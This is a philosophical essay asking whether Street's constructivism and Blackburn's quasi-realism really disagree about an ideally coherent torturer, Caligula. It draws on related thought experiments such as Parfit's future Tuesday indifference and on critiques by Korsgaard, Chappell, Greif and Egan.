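# Creeping minimalism and alien evaluators: do constructivists and quasi-realists really disagree?

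## What is being asked when we call a coherent alien evaluator mistaken?

The ideally coherent Caligula is an imaginary character in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. He shares a name with the Roman emperor whom most people remember as a sadist. He values torturing others for fun above everything else. He has his facts right, his values do not conflict, and he takes whatever steps his ends require. Philosophers disagree about whether he is mistaken about anything or is just horrible.

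Sharon Street and Simon Blackburn give answers that seem to clash. Street, who calls her position Humean constructivism, holds that a man like Caligula may have no reason at all to be moral. Blackburn, who gave quasi-realism its name, condemns him and calls his judgements false. The clash is odd because both philosophers deny that values exist independently of any valuing outlook in the way that robust realists claim. Either one of them is mistaken, or the two verdicts do not conflict in the way they appear to. Caligula stands in for any alien evaluator, meaning an agent, human or not, whose basic values differ radically from ours.

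### Where Caligula comes from

The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented the perfectly consistent lover of torture, but later writers disagree about where. Carla Bagnoli credits his 1990 book. Others point to Gibbard (1999), *Morality as consistency in living*, an article on the lectures of the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, cites page 145 of that article for the example, and *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* cites the article too. The 1999 attribution is better supported. It also makes more sense, because Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to morality, and this character is the obvious case to try against her. The 1990 book does contain a similar character, an ideally coherent anorexic, which may be how the mix-up began.

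Descriptions of Caligula differ on whether he can value anything besides the suffering of others. In Barros's version, his single policy in life is to maximise that suffering. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he values torture "above all else", which leaves room for him to value other things less. A man who ranks torture first might also enjoy music, and so have a small reason to go to a concert instead of torturing someone. Writers also differ over what Street concludes about him. According to Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, her Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun, while according to the encyclopedia he has no reason at all not to. These claims are different because a conclusive reason may still outweigh a reason on the other side. The stronger version makes a cleaner test, so from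 here on "Caligula" means a man whose outlook contains nothing that counts against torture.

The coherent alien evaluator was first raised as an objection to constructivism. If reasons depend on what an agent values, and coherence is the main standard for values, then a constructivist seems to have no way of criticising such an evaluator. Korsgaard answers that he could not exist, because the formal requirements on valuing rule him out. Street, in a 2009 article on "ideally coherent eccentrics", instead accepted him as a real possibility. *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (Street 2012) sets out what she thinks follows if valuing as such does not commit an agent to morality. Many constructivists read this as an admission of weakness. Barros, who defends her, thinks the conclusion is easier to accept than it looks.

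Barros also points out that the case is artificial, since no real person is as coherent as Caligula is stipulated to be. Stipulating his consistency lets us examine whatever else we object to in him. But it also puts us in a strange position, because pointing out inconsistencies is one of the main things people do when they argue about values. Some of our unease may come from still expecting him to contradict himself somewhere. Barros guesses that part of the unease would fade if people fully accepted the stipulation, though very unlikely all of it. He offers this as a hypothesis that needs testing, but it is a reason for caution when an intuition about Caligula seems to settle a point.

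### What the rival views are about

Much of the argument depends on what "reason" means. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anybody. For example, McHugh and Way (2022) note in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* that the fact that a pub has beer may be a reason to go there. A normative reason differs from a motive, which explains what someone did. Caligula's pleasure in other people's pain explains his conduct, but it leaves open whether their pain is a reason for him to stop.

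"Torture is wrong" is a first-order claim, made within ethics. Claims about what kind of claim this is, or what could make it true, belong to metaethics. People can agree on a first-order claim but disagree about its metaethics. For example, Guardo imagines a realist called Shanna who agrees with a constructivist that the deliciousness of some chocolate cookies was a reason to eat them all, but disagrees about what it is for the deliciousness to be a reason.

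Shanna, a robust realist, believes in normative facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes and cannot be restated in purely descriptive terms. If she is right, and the wrongness of torture is one of them, then Caligula has missed a fact, much as someone with excellent logic might be ignorant of chemistry.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A similar question roughly separates realists from constructivists. Do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? Realists choose the first answer and constructivists the second. Contemporary constructivism owes a good deal to John Rawls, who held that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to without knowing who they were going to be. Rawls applied this idea only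 to justice, but Street extends it to all reasons for action. As Guardo reports Street's definition, a consideration is a reason for someone when the judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Street calls all of a person's evaluative judgements and attitudes together the practical standpoint.

This does not make a person infallible. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts Street's example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that only a plane will get her there in time. She still has a reason to take the plane, because her own judgement commits her to the means, whatever they turn out to be. So a constructivist can often say that people are wrong about their reasons. But on Street's version, at least, the constructivist cannot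 say this about Caligula on the same grounds, because by stipulation he has overlooked nothing of this kind.

Korsgaard is also a constructivist, and her view shows that calling morality "objective" can mean either that it holds for everyone or that it exists independently of everyone. She agrees that reasons depend on an agent's standpoint, but she thinks every such standpoint, properly worked out, leads to the same moral reasons. Morality on her view is therefore objective only in the first sense. Street calls such views Kantian and contrasts them with her own, on which nothing guarantees that different starting points will converge.

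Expressivists start instead by asking what a person is doing when she makes a moral judgement. They answer that she is holding a practical attitude, such as disapproval or a plan, which her words express. Someone who says "torture is wrong" is not fundamentally reporting a moral fact or her own psychology. Gibbard is an expressivist. The standard worry is that expressivists are not entitled to large parts of ordinary moral speech. For example, if Caligula's moral judgements are attitudes, it is unclear how they could be false. Quasi-realism tries to answer this worry by showing that an expressivist may say what everyone else says, including that moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what we happen to feel. Quasi-realists therefore do not fit neatly into the division between realists and constructivists. Blackburn sides with the realists on the *Euthyphro* question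 but rejects their account of what a moral judgement is.

One way to explain what "mistaken" means here is to use minimalism about truth, the view that "'p' is true" means no more than p. To call it true that torture is wrong is to say that torture is wrong. Anyone entitled to say the second is entitled to say the first, and adding "true" brings no further commitment about what the universe contains. "False" works the same way. If Caligula thinks torture is fine, then to call his thought false is to say that torture is not fine. This suits quasi-realists, perhaps too well. James Dreier gave the name "creeping minimalism" to the spread of such readings to words like "fact" and "belief", until it becomes hard to say what separates an expressivist from a realist.

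### Six things one might say about him

"Caligula is mistaken" can mean several things, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion. A person who says it might have any of the following six sentences in mind.

1. What he does is wrong.
2. We have reason to stop him.
3. He has reason to stop.
4. He is mistaken about his reasons.
5. He is irrational.
6. His acts would be wrong even if we all approved of them.

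Suppose a magistrate is trying a man for a revenge killing. The man lives by a code of vendetta, planned the killing for months, knew exactly what he was doing, and regrets none of it. The magistrate thinks the killing was wrong, and would have been wrong even if the whole district, herself included, had cheered. She is sure the court has reason to imprison him. But she does not find him irrational, and she thinks he had no reason to spare his victim, because nothing he cared about counted in favor of doing so. She concludes that he was not mistaken about his reasons either. Her clerk agrees with her about everything else, including the sentence, but thinks the victim's life was a reason to hold back, whatever the killer cared about, and that the killer failed to see it. Neither view is obviously self-contradictory.

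The magistrate does have to give up, in Caligula's case, the assumption that there are good practical reasons to do what morality requires. Nye observes in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* that we assume this most of the time. Someone who thinks it holds necessarily, for every agent, will infer "he has reason to stop" from "what he does is wrong" and will think the magistrate confused, but those who take it as a fair generalisation about the people we usually meet can drop it for Caligula. Whether every wrongdoer has reason to stop is thus a substantive question, which the meanings of the words do not obviously settle.

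Some of the six are harder to separate than the magistrate's case suggests. Caligula believes that he has no reason to stop. If a speaker says that he does have one, then by minimalism she may also call his belief false, and she seems to need no further commitment to say "he is mistaken about his reasons". In ordinary use, though, "mistaken" often suggests that the person could have found the error by thinking harder or looking again, which the traveller to Rome could have done but Caligula could not. A speaker who calls Caligula mistaken may therefore mean only to contradict him, or she may be accusing him of a slip that he could correct, and it helps to check which she means.

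If "irrational" means incoherent, or careless about means and facts, then the alien evaluator is not irrational, because we have stipulated that he is coherent and careful about both. Anyone who still wants to call him irrational needs a further standard of rationality that applies to what a person values as well as to how those values fit together, and finding his values revolting does not supply one.

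The claim that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is about what would be the case if our attitudes changed, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about why torture is wrong. Quasi-realists want to say that kicking dogs is not wrong because we disapprove of it; we disapprove of it because it is wrong. Berker (2020) argues in *Quasi-Dependence* that their usual way of making sense of such remarks mistakenly treats dependence as a matter of whether one thing would vary with another. Someone can think that wrongness depends on our attitudes without thinking that it would vary with them. She might believe that the wrongness of torture rests on the attitudes we actually have, and then apply those attitudes to an imagined world in which everyone enjoys torture. She would condemn torture there too, and so accept that it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, while still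 believing that wrongness depends on us.

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of claim "his acts would be wrong even if we all approved" is. Quasi-realists read it as a moral claim, roughly a condemnation of torture that extends to cases where we have all come to like it. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take the independence of morality from our minds to be a metaethical notion, and that quasi-realists have no plausible explanation of how so many people could misunderstand their own words. A constructivist and a quasi-realist who both accept the sentence may therefore be accepting different claims.

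Street and Blackburn may differ roughly as the magistrate and her clerk do, or they may differ instead in how they explain what we are doing when we judge a man like Caligula at all. Which of the six sentences do they actually dispute, and does their answer affect how we ought to treat him?

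## Why does Street hold that such an agent has no reason to be moral?

Street derives her verdict on Caligula from a general account of what reasons are. She set out the account in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and applied it to Caligula and some other strange characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The derivation takes a few steps, and a critic has to reject one of them.

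### From valuing to reasons

Constructivists often start with a procedure and say that the right answers are whatever it produces, as Rawls did for justice. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, finds this way of defining constructivism inadequate and starts with the practical standpoint instead. A creature has a practical standpoint if it takes at least some things to be better or worse than others, or to call for some response. Even a simple organism can have one. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, recounts a thought experiment of Street's in which one such organism values only its own survival and another values only its own death, and both have practical standpoints. A human being's standpoint contains many judgements, most of which she has never put into words.

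Street grounds reasons in judgements, not desires. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on her 2008 article, retells her example of a man whose diseased leg will kill him unless a surgeon amputates it. He can want both to live and to keep the leg. But if he judges that he has conclusive reason to stay alive, that judgement commits him to the operation, however he feels about it. The post takes Street to mean little more by "desire" than a passing whim, and acknowledges that a richer notion of desire might make the distinction unnecessary. Caligula poses the same problem with or without that distinction, since he endorses his cruelty on reflection.

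Street holds that a commitment to the means is part of what valuing an end is. She can't derive the commitment from a principle of rationality, that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends, because such a principle would be a normative truth that held whatever anyone valued, and she denies that there are any. Suppose Joe thinks that he must be home before midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, yet thinks he has no reason to catch it. On Street's view, as Greif explains, Joe is failing to judge that he must get home, whatever words he uses, rather than judging badly, just as a "parent" without children is not a parent. The same applies to someone who claims to judge, at the same time, that he has a reason to do something and that he has no reason to do it.

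Street tells us little about how a reason follows from a standpoint beyond these two norms and the role of the non-normative facts. On her view, X is a reason for the agent to do Y just when that judgement follows, by the norms that are part of valuing as such, from the agent's other judgements about reasons together with the non-normative facts, whether or not the agent knows those facts. Street deliberately keeps those norms minimal. They include no rule that only kind values generate reasons, because people who value cruel things are still valuing them.

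### How an agent gets its own reasons wrong

Suppose the organism that values survival finds a plant that looks edible but is poisonous, and judges that it has a reason to eat it. S contains the value of survival and F contains the fact that the plant is poisonous, so by the means-end norm the organism has a reason to leave the plant alone. It is wrong about its reasons, even if it never finds out. The organism that values death has a reason to eat the same plant. Neither organism is wrong about its basic value, because neither has another value that could count against it.

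A creature with many values can also be wrong about one of them. Greif discusses Street's example of Alex, a smoker who knowingly trades his future health for present pleasure. Alex also believes he has strong reasons to finish certain projects in his seventies, and he will need good health to do so, so by his own standards he may be giving his health too little weight. Greif objects that Street has no way to tell this kind of mistake from a change of values. If Alex sees all of this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking, perhaps he has stopped caring so much about his seventies, in which case he has made no mistake. This objection seems too quick, because if Alex still makes plans for those projects and lies awake worrying about his lungs, his standpoint still contains the values he is neglecting. The distinction can be real even if nobody can apply it with confidence in some cases.

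Conflicts between judgements raise a harder question. In another of Street's examples, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to lead a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street gives priority to the judgement about her life because it is more deeply hers, since it supports, and draws support from, many other things she cares about. Greif asks where this priority comes from. Someone who acts on the weaker of two values may be foolish, but he is surely still valuing, so the rule that deeper judgements take priority doesn't look like part of N. If it is a substantive norm of good reasoning, then Street is relying on the kind of norm she set out to do without. Her best reply is probably that the depth of a judgement is a fact about the standpoint, and that we cannot say what follows from a standpoint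 as a whole if we treat all its parts as equal. She also accepts that some conflicts have no answer. Greif's objection may leave ordinary people with fewer definite reasons than she would like, but it does not give Caligula a reason to stop, because he has no conflicts.

In Caligula's case, S contains his love of torture and whatever else he values, none of which counts against torture. F contains his victims' pain, which he knows about, and N contains only the thin norms. Together they don't yield the judgement that the pain is a reason for him to stop, so on Street's account it isn't one for him. Our horror doesn't change this, because Street holds that the agent's standpoint determines his reasons, not the standpoint of whoever is talking about him. One advantage of this view is that two people who argue about Caligula's reasons are arguing about the same thing.

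### The realist's and the Kantian's ways out

A realist will reply that Caligula's victims give him a reason whatever he values. Street's main argument against this is what she calls the Darwinian Dilemma, which Guardo sets out. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value. Suppose there are also normative facts that do not depend on anyone's valuing. If selection had nothing to do with those facts, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them, and we should conclude that most of our values are probably wrong. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the facts, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a better explanation. Parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants whether or not they were perceiving a normative fact. Street concludes that a realist must choose between scepticism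 and bad science, and would do better to give up realism. Guardo points out a gap in this argument, since scepticism could be unattractive but true. Even so, the argument explains why Street won't say that Caligula has missed a fact.

Korsgaard's way of avoiding Street's conclusion doesn't require any such facts. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows. A reflective person can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, so she needs reasons. She finds them in descriptions under which she values herself, for instance as a mother or a teacher. She can question any of these and may give it up, but she can't give up needing some such description, and she needs one simply because she is a reflective human being. So in valuing anything at all, she implicitly values her own humanity. Korsgaard adds that reasons are by nature shareable, so valuing humanity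 in oneself commits one to valuing it in others. If she is right, Caligula's enthusiasm for torture already commits him to valuing the people he tortures, and he seems coherent only because we haven't followed his commitments far enough.

Street thinks Korsgaard's argument goes wrong when the person steps back from all her values at once. On Street's account, we can only judge whether a value is correct by other values, so someone who sets all of hers aside has no standard left for deciding whether she should value anything. She therefore doesn't need a value that survives this exercise, and Korsgaard has not shown that humanity must be that value. The last step, from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, is also open to doubt. A man might value his own humanity and be indifferent to everyone else's, and it's hard to see why that would mean he values nothing. Street concludes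 that where human beings do share reasons, it is because they have similar starting points and circumstances, which she attributes to a common human nature.

According to Guardo, Street made one exception in 2016, when she claimed that every practical standpoint yields at least one conclusion, constructivism itself, because the Darwinian Dilemma is sound from all of them. Without this claim, a realist could dismiss constructivism as false relative to his own standpoint. But Guardo thinks the claim conflicts with Street's view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who accepts what her evidence makes likely unless the conclusion would make her severely depressed. Scepticism about value would do that, so the Dilemma fails from her standpoint. Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem for Street, because actual realists accept ordinary standards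 of evidence, and they are the people she wants to convince.

### The coherent eccentrics

Critics complain that constructivism gives some people too many reasons, such as Caligula's reason to torture, and others too few. On this view, a passer-by who could save a drowning child without any sacrifice seems to have no reason to do so if he doesn't judge that he has one. The second complaint is easier to answer for most real people, because a reason does not require an explicit judgement, and nearly everyone cares about something from which a reason to save the child would follow. The exception is someone whose whole outlook is indifferent to the child, and Street has to treat him as she treats Caligula.

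In the 2009 article, Street accepts such characters and looks at them more closely, because she says a theory of value must prove itself on hypothetical cases too. One of them is an ideally coherent anorexic, who values having a trim figure above everything else, including her life. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street's suggestion that we might say "Go for it" after long talks had assured us that this woman was consistent and understood the facts. The case is shocking at first because we imagine a real patient, who would almost certainly also care about her friends or her work, and on reflection might think thinness a stupid thing to die for. The ideally coherent anorexic has no such commitments, and Street thinks that once we really imagine her without them, it becomes less obvious that she is making a mistake.

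The article takes its title from a hedonist imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The hedonist cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay that quotes Parfit's description, gives the usual reaction, which is that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. If that reaction is right, an agent can be coherent and still be wrong about his reasons, and Street's account fails in a case that has nothing to do with morality.

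Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man stops being indifferent when Tuesday arrives. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, so he is not very coherent. (Parfit's wording fits this version, since his hedonist cares in the normal way about what happens to him while it is Tuesday.) *The Politics of the Self* similarly notes that such conflicts matter because our past and future selves interfere with one another. Stability over time is therefore an important good for us, as it would not be for imagined beings whose stages left one another alone. In Street's second version, the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels the pain but is detached from it, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. Scheduling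 his operations on Tuesdays no longer seems so mad.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replies, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He may be responding to a difference in how the pain feels, which is an ordinary thing to care about. A test for real Tuesday indifference has to keep the experience the same, so Chappell has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by an experience machine. If necessary, Indy is brainwashed on the Tuesday into thinking it is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's hedonist.

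Street's best response is to accept his choice of Tuesday. A constructivist can explain part of our reaction by the fact that the man in the machine will be begging for it to stop, and we naturally side with him. But by her own account he would be begging because he is wrong about the date, so his pleas don't show that he chose badly. She must then say that a fully informed and coherent man with this preference has reason to choose the greater suffering. That position is consistent, and anyone who already holds her account of reasons can accept it. But Chappell has shown that looking more closely at such an agent does not always make the verdict easier to accept. It did in Indy's case because Street had given him a psychology in which the pain hardly mattered.

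### Caligula's reasons and our own

It would be terrible to tell Caligula to "go for it." Respect for the anorexic's choices might move us to let her harm herself, but Caligula's victims have not chosen what he does to them. Street can respond to him differently because her account ties each person's reasons to that person's own standpoint. Our standpoints include a horror of torture, so we have reason to hate what he does, to warn people about him and to lock him up, and these reasons are no weaker because he doesn't share them. But we can no longer complain that he is ignoring a reason of his own.

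Street need not say that Caligula acts rightly. Greif thinks she must, because he reads her as holding that all talk of right and wrong translates into talk about people's reasons, and if "he acts rightly" means "he has most reason to do it", then Caligula acts rightly. But in 2012 Street asked whether valuing as such commits an agent to morality. If "moral" just meant "what the agent has most reason to do", the answer would trivially be yes. Her question makes sense only if morality has some content of its own, such as concern for other people, so that we can first ask what it requires and then whether a given agent has reason, overall, to comply. Caligula's acts can then be as immoral as any acts could be, although he has no reason to avoid them. Someone who still wants to translate moral talk into talk about reasons can say that "he acts wrongly" is about the reasons the rest of us have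 to condemn and prevent what he does.

The same distinction helps with another of Greif's objections. A former member of the Ku Klux Klan deeply regrets having joined. Suppose that when he joined he had his facts right and was thoroughly racist, with no deeper values that opposed his racism. On Street's account he then had no reason not to join, and Greif infers that his regret must be a mistake. The inference assumes that to regret an act is to think that one had conclusive reason, at the time, not to do it. Regret is sometimes like that, but the man may instead be judging by his present values that what he did was vile, without supposing that his former self had any reason to agree. This may not capture everything in deep regret. Many people would add that he should have known better, and Street can't say this of him.

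Street holds that people can still be wrong about reasons, even if reasons vary with standpoints in this way. She compares reasons to time order in physics. Einstein showed that the time order of events can be relative to a frame of reference. Two observers in relative motion may disagree about which of two distant events came first, and each may be right relative to his own frame. But someone who thought that iPhones came before dinosaurs would still be wrong. Reasons, she says, are likewise relative to one more thing than we had supposed.

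The comparison does support her claim about error, as the poisonous plant did, but her example is a little too favourable. A signal could have travelled from the dinosaurs to the first iPhone, and physicists hold that events related in that way have the same order in every frame, so a person who reverses them is wrong relative to all observers. The counterpart in ethics would be a reason that every standpoint yields. Korsgaard argues that there are such reasons, and Street denies it. Caligula's case resembles that of the two distant events, where each frame has a correct answer but there is no fact about which frame is the right one.

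### Agents who are not coherent

Coherence protects Caligula from criticism, but *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that an incoherent agent is harder for a constructivist to deal with than a coherent one. Suppose you judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. You judge that you ought to order the soup and also that you ought to order the salad, though you know you can't have both. You can see that both dishes are tasty and filling, but you don't treat this as a reason to order either. On Street's view, a head-on conflict like this means that you have made neither judgement, so neither gives you a reason. It seems to follow that you have no reason to order either dish. Most of us would say that you have some reason to order each and are confused.

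How deeply a judgement is held can't break the tie here as it did with the chili, since nobody's deepest commitments depend on soup. Your judgement that you ought to have lunch doesn't help the constructivist either, because the norm that Street counts as part of valuing covers only necessary means, and soup is only a sufficient means of having lunch. If Street extended the norm to sufficient means, someone who ought to relieve her hunger would have a reason to kill herself, because that would also relieve it. Some philosophers accept such reasons and call them very weak. The paper argues that Street can't easily agree, because a woman who firmly judges that she has no reason to kill herself would still have one, and a faint, implied judgement would override one of her deepest. Nor can Street easily exempt means that an agent rejects. If she also exempted rejected means that are necessary,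 the traveller who must get to Rome but sees no reason to board a plane would lose her reason to go to Rome.

The best reply is to accept the result and show that it does little damage to Street's view. Anyone who thinks tasty food is generally worth eating already has a reason to order each dish, and the objection works only because the example removes that judgement. Without it, you still judge that you ought to have lunch, and having one dish or the other is a necessary means to that. The paper grants in a footnote that Street can derive a reason to have the soup or the salad. So she can tell you to pick one and needn't tell you to go hungry, which the paper rightly calls unreasonable.

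The reply is harder to accept when the judgements concern something more serious than lunch. A sadist might judge that he ought to torture a prisoner and also judge, just as deeply, that he ought to leave the prisoner alone. On Street's account the two judgements cancel out, so the sadist has no reason to spare the prisoner unless something else in his outlook favours mercy. He has no reason to torture the prisoner either, whereas Caligula, whose judgements are consistent, does have a reason to torture.

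## What does a quasi-realist say about the same agent?

A quasi-realist judges Caligula from the quasi-realist's own standpoint rather than Caligula's. When Blackburn condemns torture, he expresses his own attitude, which covers torture wherever it happens and whoever enjoys it. He is judging Caligula's delight too, so Caligula's coherence doesn't stop him from condemning the torture. It is harder to see how someone who thinks moral judgements are attitudes can also say that torture would still be wrong if all those attitudes changed.

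### Kicking dogs in a world that approves of it

Suppose a guest keeps his shoes on in a house whose owners think it wrong to wear shoes indoors. Most of us would say that this is wrong, but only because the owners think it is. We reach this answer by thinking about what guests owe their hosts. Most of us would also say that kicking dogs for fun, Blackburn's usual example, would still be wrong if everyone came to think it was fine, because it would hurt the dogs just as much. Here too we reach our answer by moral reflection on what matters in the case.

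Blackburn thinks every question about whether wrongness depends on our attitudes is a moral question. "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing", he writes. As *Quasi-Dependence* reconstructs his argument, he takes "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean that if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong. Someone who accepts that conditional is ready to drop her disapproval in any situation where people approve of kicking dogs. Blackburn finds that state of mind repugnant, so he rejects the conditional, and he takes himself to be making a moral claim in rejecting it.

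Even if wrongness is a matter of attitudes, it need not vanish when the attitudes do. If I imagine a world where everybody, including me, enjoys kicking dogs, I judge it by the attitudes I have now, so I think I have become a worse person in it. We judge the past in the same way, and don't conclude that bear-baiting was all right when crowds enjoyed it.

Blackburn explains the general form of the claim in a reply to Street, who had argued that her evolutionary case against realism also works against quasi-realism. In his example, Ben thinks it would have been wrong to kick dogs even if we had thought it right. Ann, raised in a less sentimental culture, thinks it would have been all right even if we had thought it wrong. Both believe that some things are right or wrong whatever we think, but Blackburn holds that they agree only in that each accepts some claims of this form. He compares them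 to two people who both believe that John said something true at breakfast but have different remarks in mind.

Caligula could agree with quasi-realists that what is good doesn't depend on what we think, since he might hold that torture would be splendid even if everyone, himself included, came to condemn it. So Blackburn's disagreement with him is not about mind-independence.

### False, and vicious, but perhaps not irrational

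Once Blackburn has condemned torture, minimalism about truth lets him call Caligula's approval of it false, but calling it false doesn't further support the condemnation. Someone unsure whether torture is wrong couldn't settle the question by first finding out whether Caligula's judgement is false. The word "false" is still useful because it lets a speaker reject everything Caligula said about torture without knowing exactly what he said. It also means simply "false", not "false for us", so if Caligula calls Blackburn's judgement false by the same reasoning, the two contradict each other.

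All this concerns Caligula's judgement that torture is all right, and not his further judgement that he has no reason to stop.

Blackburn does not need to add that Caligula is irrational. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he describes a moral sensibility as taking in a representation of a situation and producing an attitude towards it. Two people can then represent a prisoner's pain equally accurately while one responds with pity and the other with glee. The book also discusses David Hume's sensible knave, who generally keeps his promises but cheats when he can profit unnoticed. Like Hume, Blackburn doubts that reasoning alone could convert such a man. The knave is dishonest, which is a serious criticism, and finding a flaw in his logic would not make it more serious.

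Blackburn's reply to Street has a similar tone. He counts sympathy among the things he is substantially certain are good, and he asks what to make of someone who rejects it. His example is Nietzsche, though he wonders whether Nietzsche disliked sympathy itself or only some idealised version of it. If Nietzsche did reject it, Blackburn says he can do little except regard him as "a bit of a weirdo, a monster, or perhaps a poser". He doesn't accuse Nietzsche of incoherence here. He also says he can worry for a while about whether he himself is wrong, and he doesn't claim to have an argument that would change Nietzsche's mind.

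### Planning for the case of being Caligula

Gibbard's version of quasi-realism explains more clearly what it is to judge that Caligula himself ought to stop. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treats judgements about what to do as plans. For example, to think that packing now is the thing to do is to plan to pack now.

People also make plans for situations they aren't in yet. A woman giving up smoking knows that she will be in the pub on Friday and will badly want a cigarette, and she plans to refuse one. Her craving is part of the situation she is planning for, but it doesn't oblige her to plan to satisfy it. She may even predict that she will give in and still plan to refuse, because predicting what she will do doesn't settle the question of what to do, which her plan answers.

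We can make plans of this kind for situations we will never be in, including other people's. Caligula is torturing a prisoner and has the power to do as he likes. He knows how much it hurts, he loves it, and nothing in him wants to stop. To judge whether he ought to stop, you suppose that you are going to be in exactly his situation, with his desires in place of your own, and you decide now, with your present outlook, what to do in it. If you decide to stop, you have judged that he ought to stop. You can make this judgement even if you are certain that anyone with those desires would carry on.

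In the second step, Gibbard's method requires you to plan for being in the palace and having no pity at all. It is easy to plan by mistake for being there with your own feelings, but that plan would only be a judgement about what you ought to do there.

Caligula's plan for the same case is to go on torturing. You and he disagree in the sense that nobody could carry out both plans, since the prisoner can't be both tortured and spared. Similarly, to judge that the prisoner's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop is to plan, for the case of being him, to count the pain in favour of stopping.

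Calling the torture wrong is a further judgement, which expresses a different plan. Baker (2021), in *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing*, describes a follower of Gibbard as treating "lying is wrong" as a plan to get angry about lying. The magistrate who tried the vendetta killer can therefore plan to be angry with people like the killer and also plan to take revenge in the case of being the killer. These plans are uncomfortable to hold together, but they don't conflict, because they are for different situations. Likewise, someone who plans always to follow his strongest desire will plan to torture in the case of being Caligula. Most of us reject that plan because we care about the prisoner, but Gibbard's account of what the judgement is doesn't rule it out.

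A plan for being Caligula is strange because nobody will ever carry it out. Gibbard's defence is roughly that we rehearse for our own lives by thinking through other people's choices, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon. This works better for Caesar, whose ambitions most of us can partly share, than for a man whose desires are so remote from ours that the rehearsal may never help us. But remoteness comes in degrees, and it would be odd if we could no longer judge what people ought to do once their desires became strange enough.

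### Which changes would be improvements

People who call others mistaken usually admit that they might be mistaken themselves. Blackburn needs to make sense of this admission without saying that our attitudes might fail to match a moral reality. He proposes that when I worry that one of my moral views is wrong, I am worrying that some improvement in my sensibility would lead me to give it up. For instance, if I learned more about what animals feel, I might no longer be able to approve of how we farm them.

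The answer then depends on what makes a change an improvement. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), explains that on Blackburn's view, what you admire determines what counts as an improvement by your lights. In *Ruling Passions*, the things Blackburn admires include information, imagination, sensitivity and maturity as well as coherence. Blackburn also argues, against Street, that becoming more coherent is not the only way to improve morally.

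A small change to the Caligula example shows why a quasi-realist should object to measuring improvement by coherence alone. Suppose that Caligula is not quite coherent, because he feels a flicker of pity when a victim is very young. Getting rid of the pity would make him more coherent but also worse, at least by the standards of anyone who admires sensitivity to suffering. If coherence were the only measure, this change would count as an improvement.

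Caligula doesn't admire sensitivity to suffering, and he thinks his own outlook is excellent. Blackburn can accept that Caligula thinks this, because it is a claim about Caligula's psychology. But whether the outlook is excellent is an evaluative question, which Blackburn has to answer by standards he himself accepts. Caligula's approval is part of the outlook Blackburn is assessing, so it doesn't settle whether that outlook is excellent.

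Blackburn uses his own standards to approve of them, which can look circular. His defence relies on an image from Otto Neurath, a philosopher of science, who compared us to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. A woman who has always admired toughness might notice that it has made her unkind to her children, and use her sympathy and honesty to revise her admiration. Later she may have to question her sympathy too. Like Street, Blackburn thinks she can question any of her values, but only by relying on her other values. Caligula can examine his values in the same way and find nothing to revise, so the method doesn't guarantee that everyone who follows it will reach the same values.

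### Could we be in Caligula's position ourselves?

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), accepts that this account of error handles many ordinary doubts about one's moral views, but argues that it fails when the error is fundamental. Suppose a belief is stable if it would survive every improving change, and a person is fundamentally in error if she has a stable but mistaken belief. On Blackburn's account, my belief is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it. But then the belief isn't stable, so I can never be fundamentally in error.

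I can say that Caligula is fundamentally wrong about morality, because his love of torture would survive every change he would count as an improvement, and I still call it a mistake. Egan concludes that quasi-realism commits me to thinking that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but I can't. The charge is awkward for Blackburn, who had said it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the defects one sees in others.

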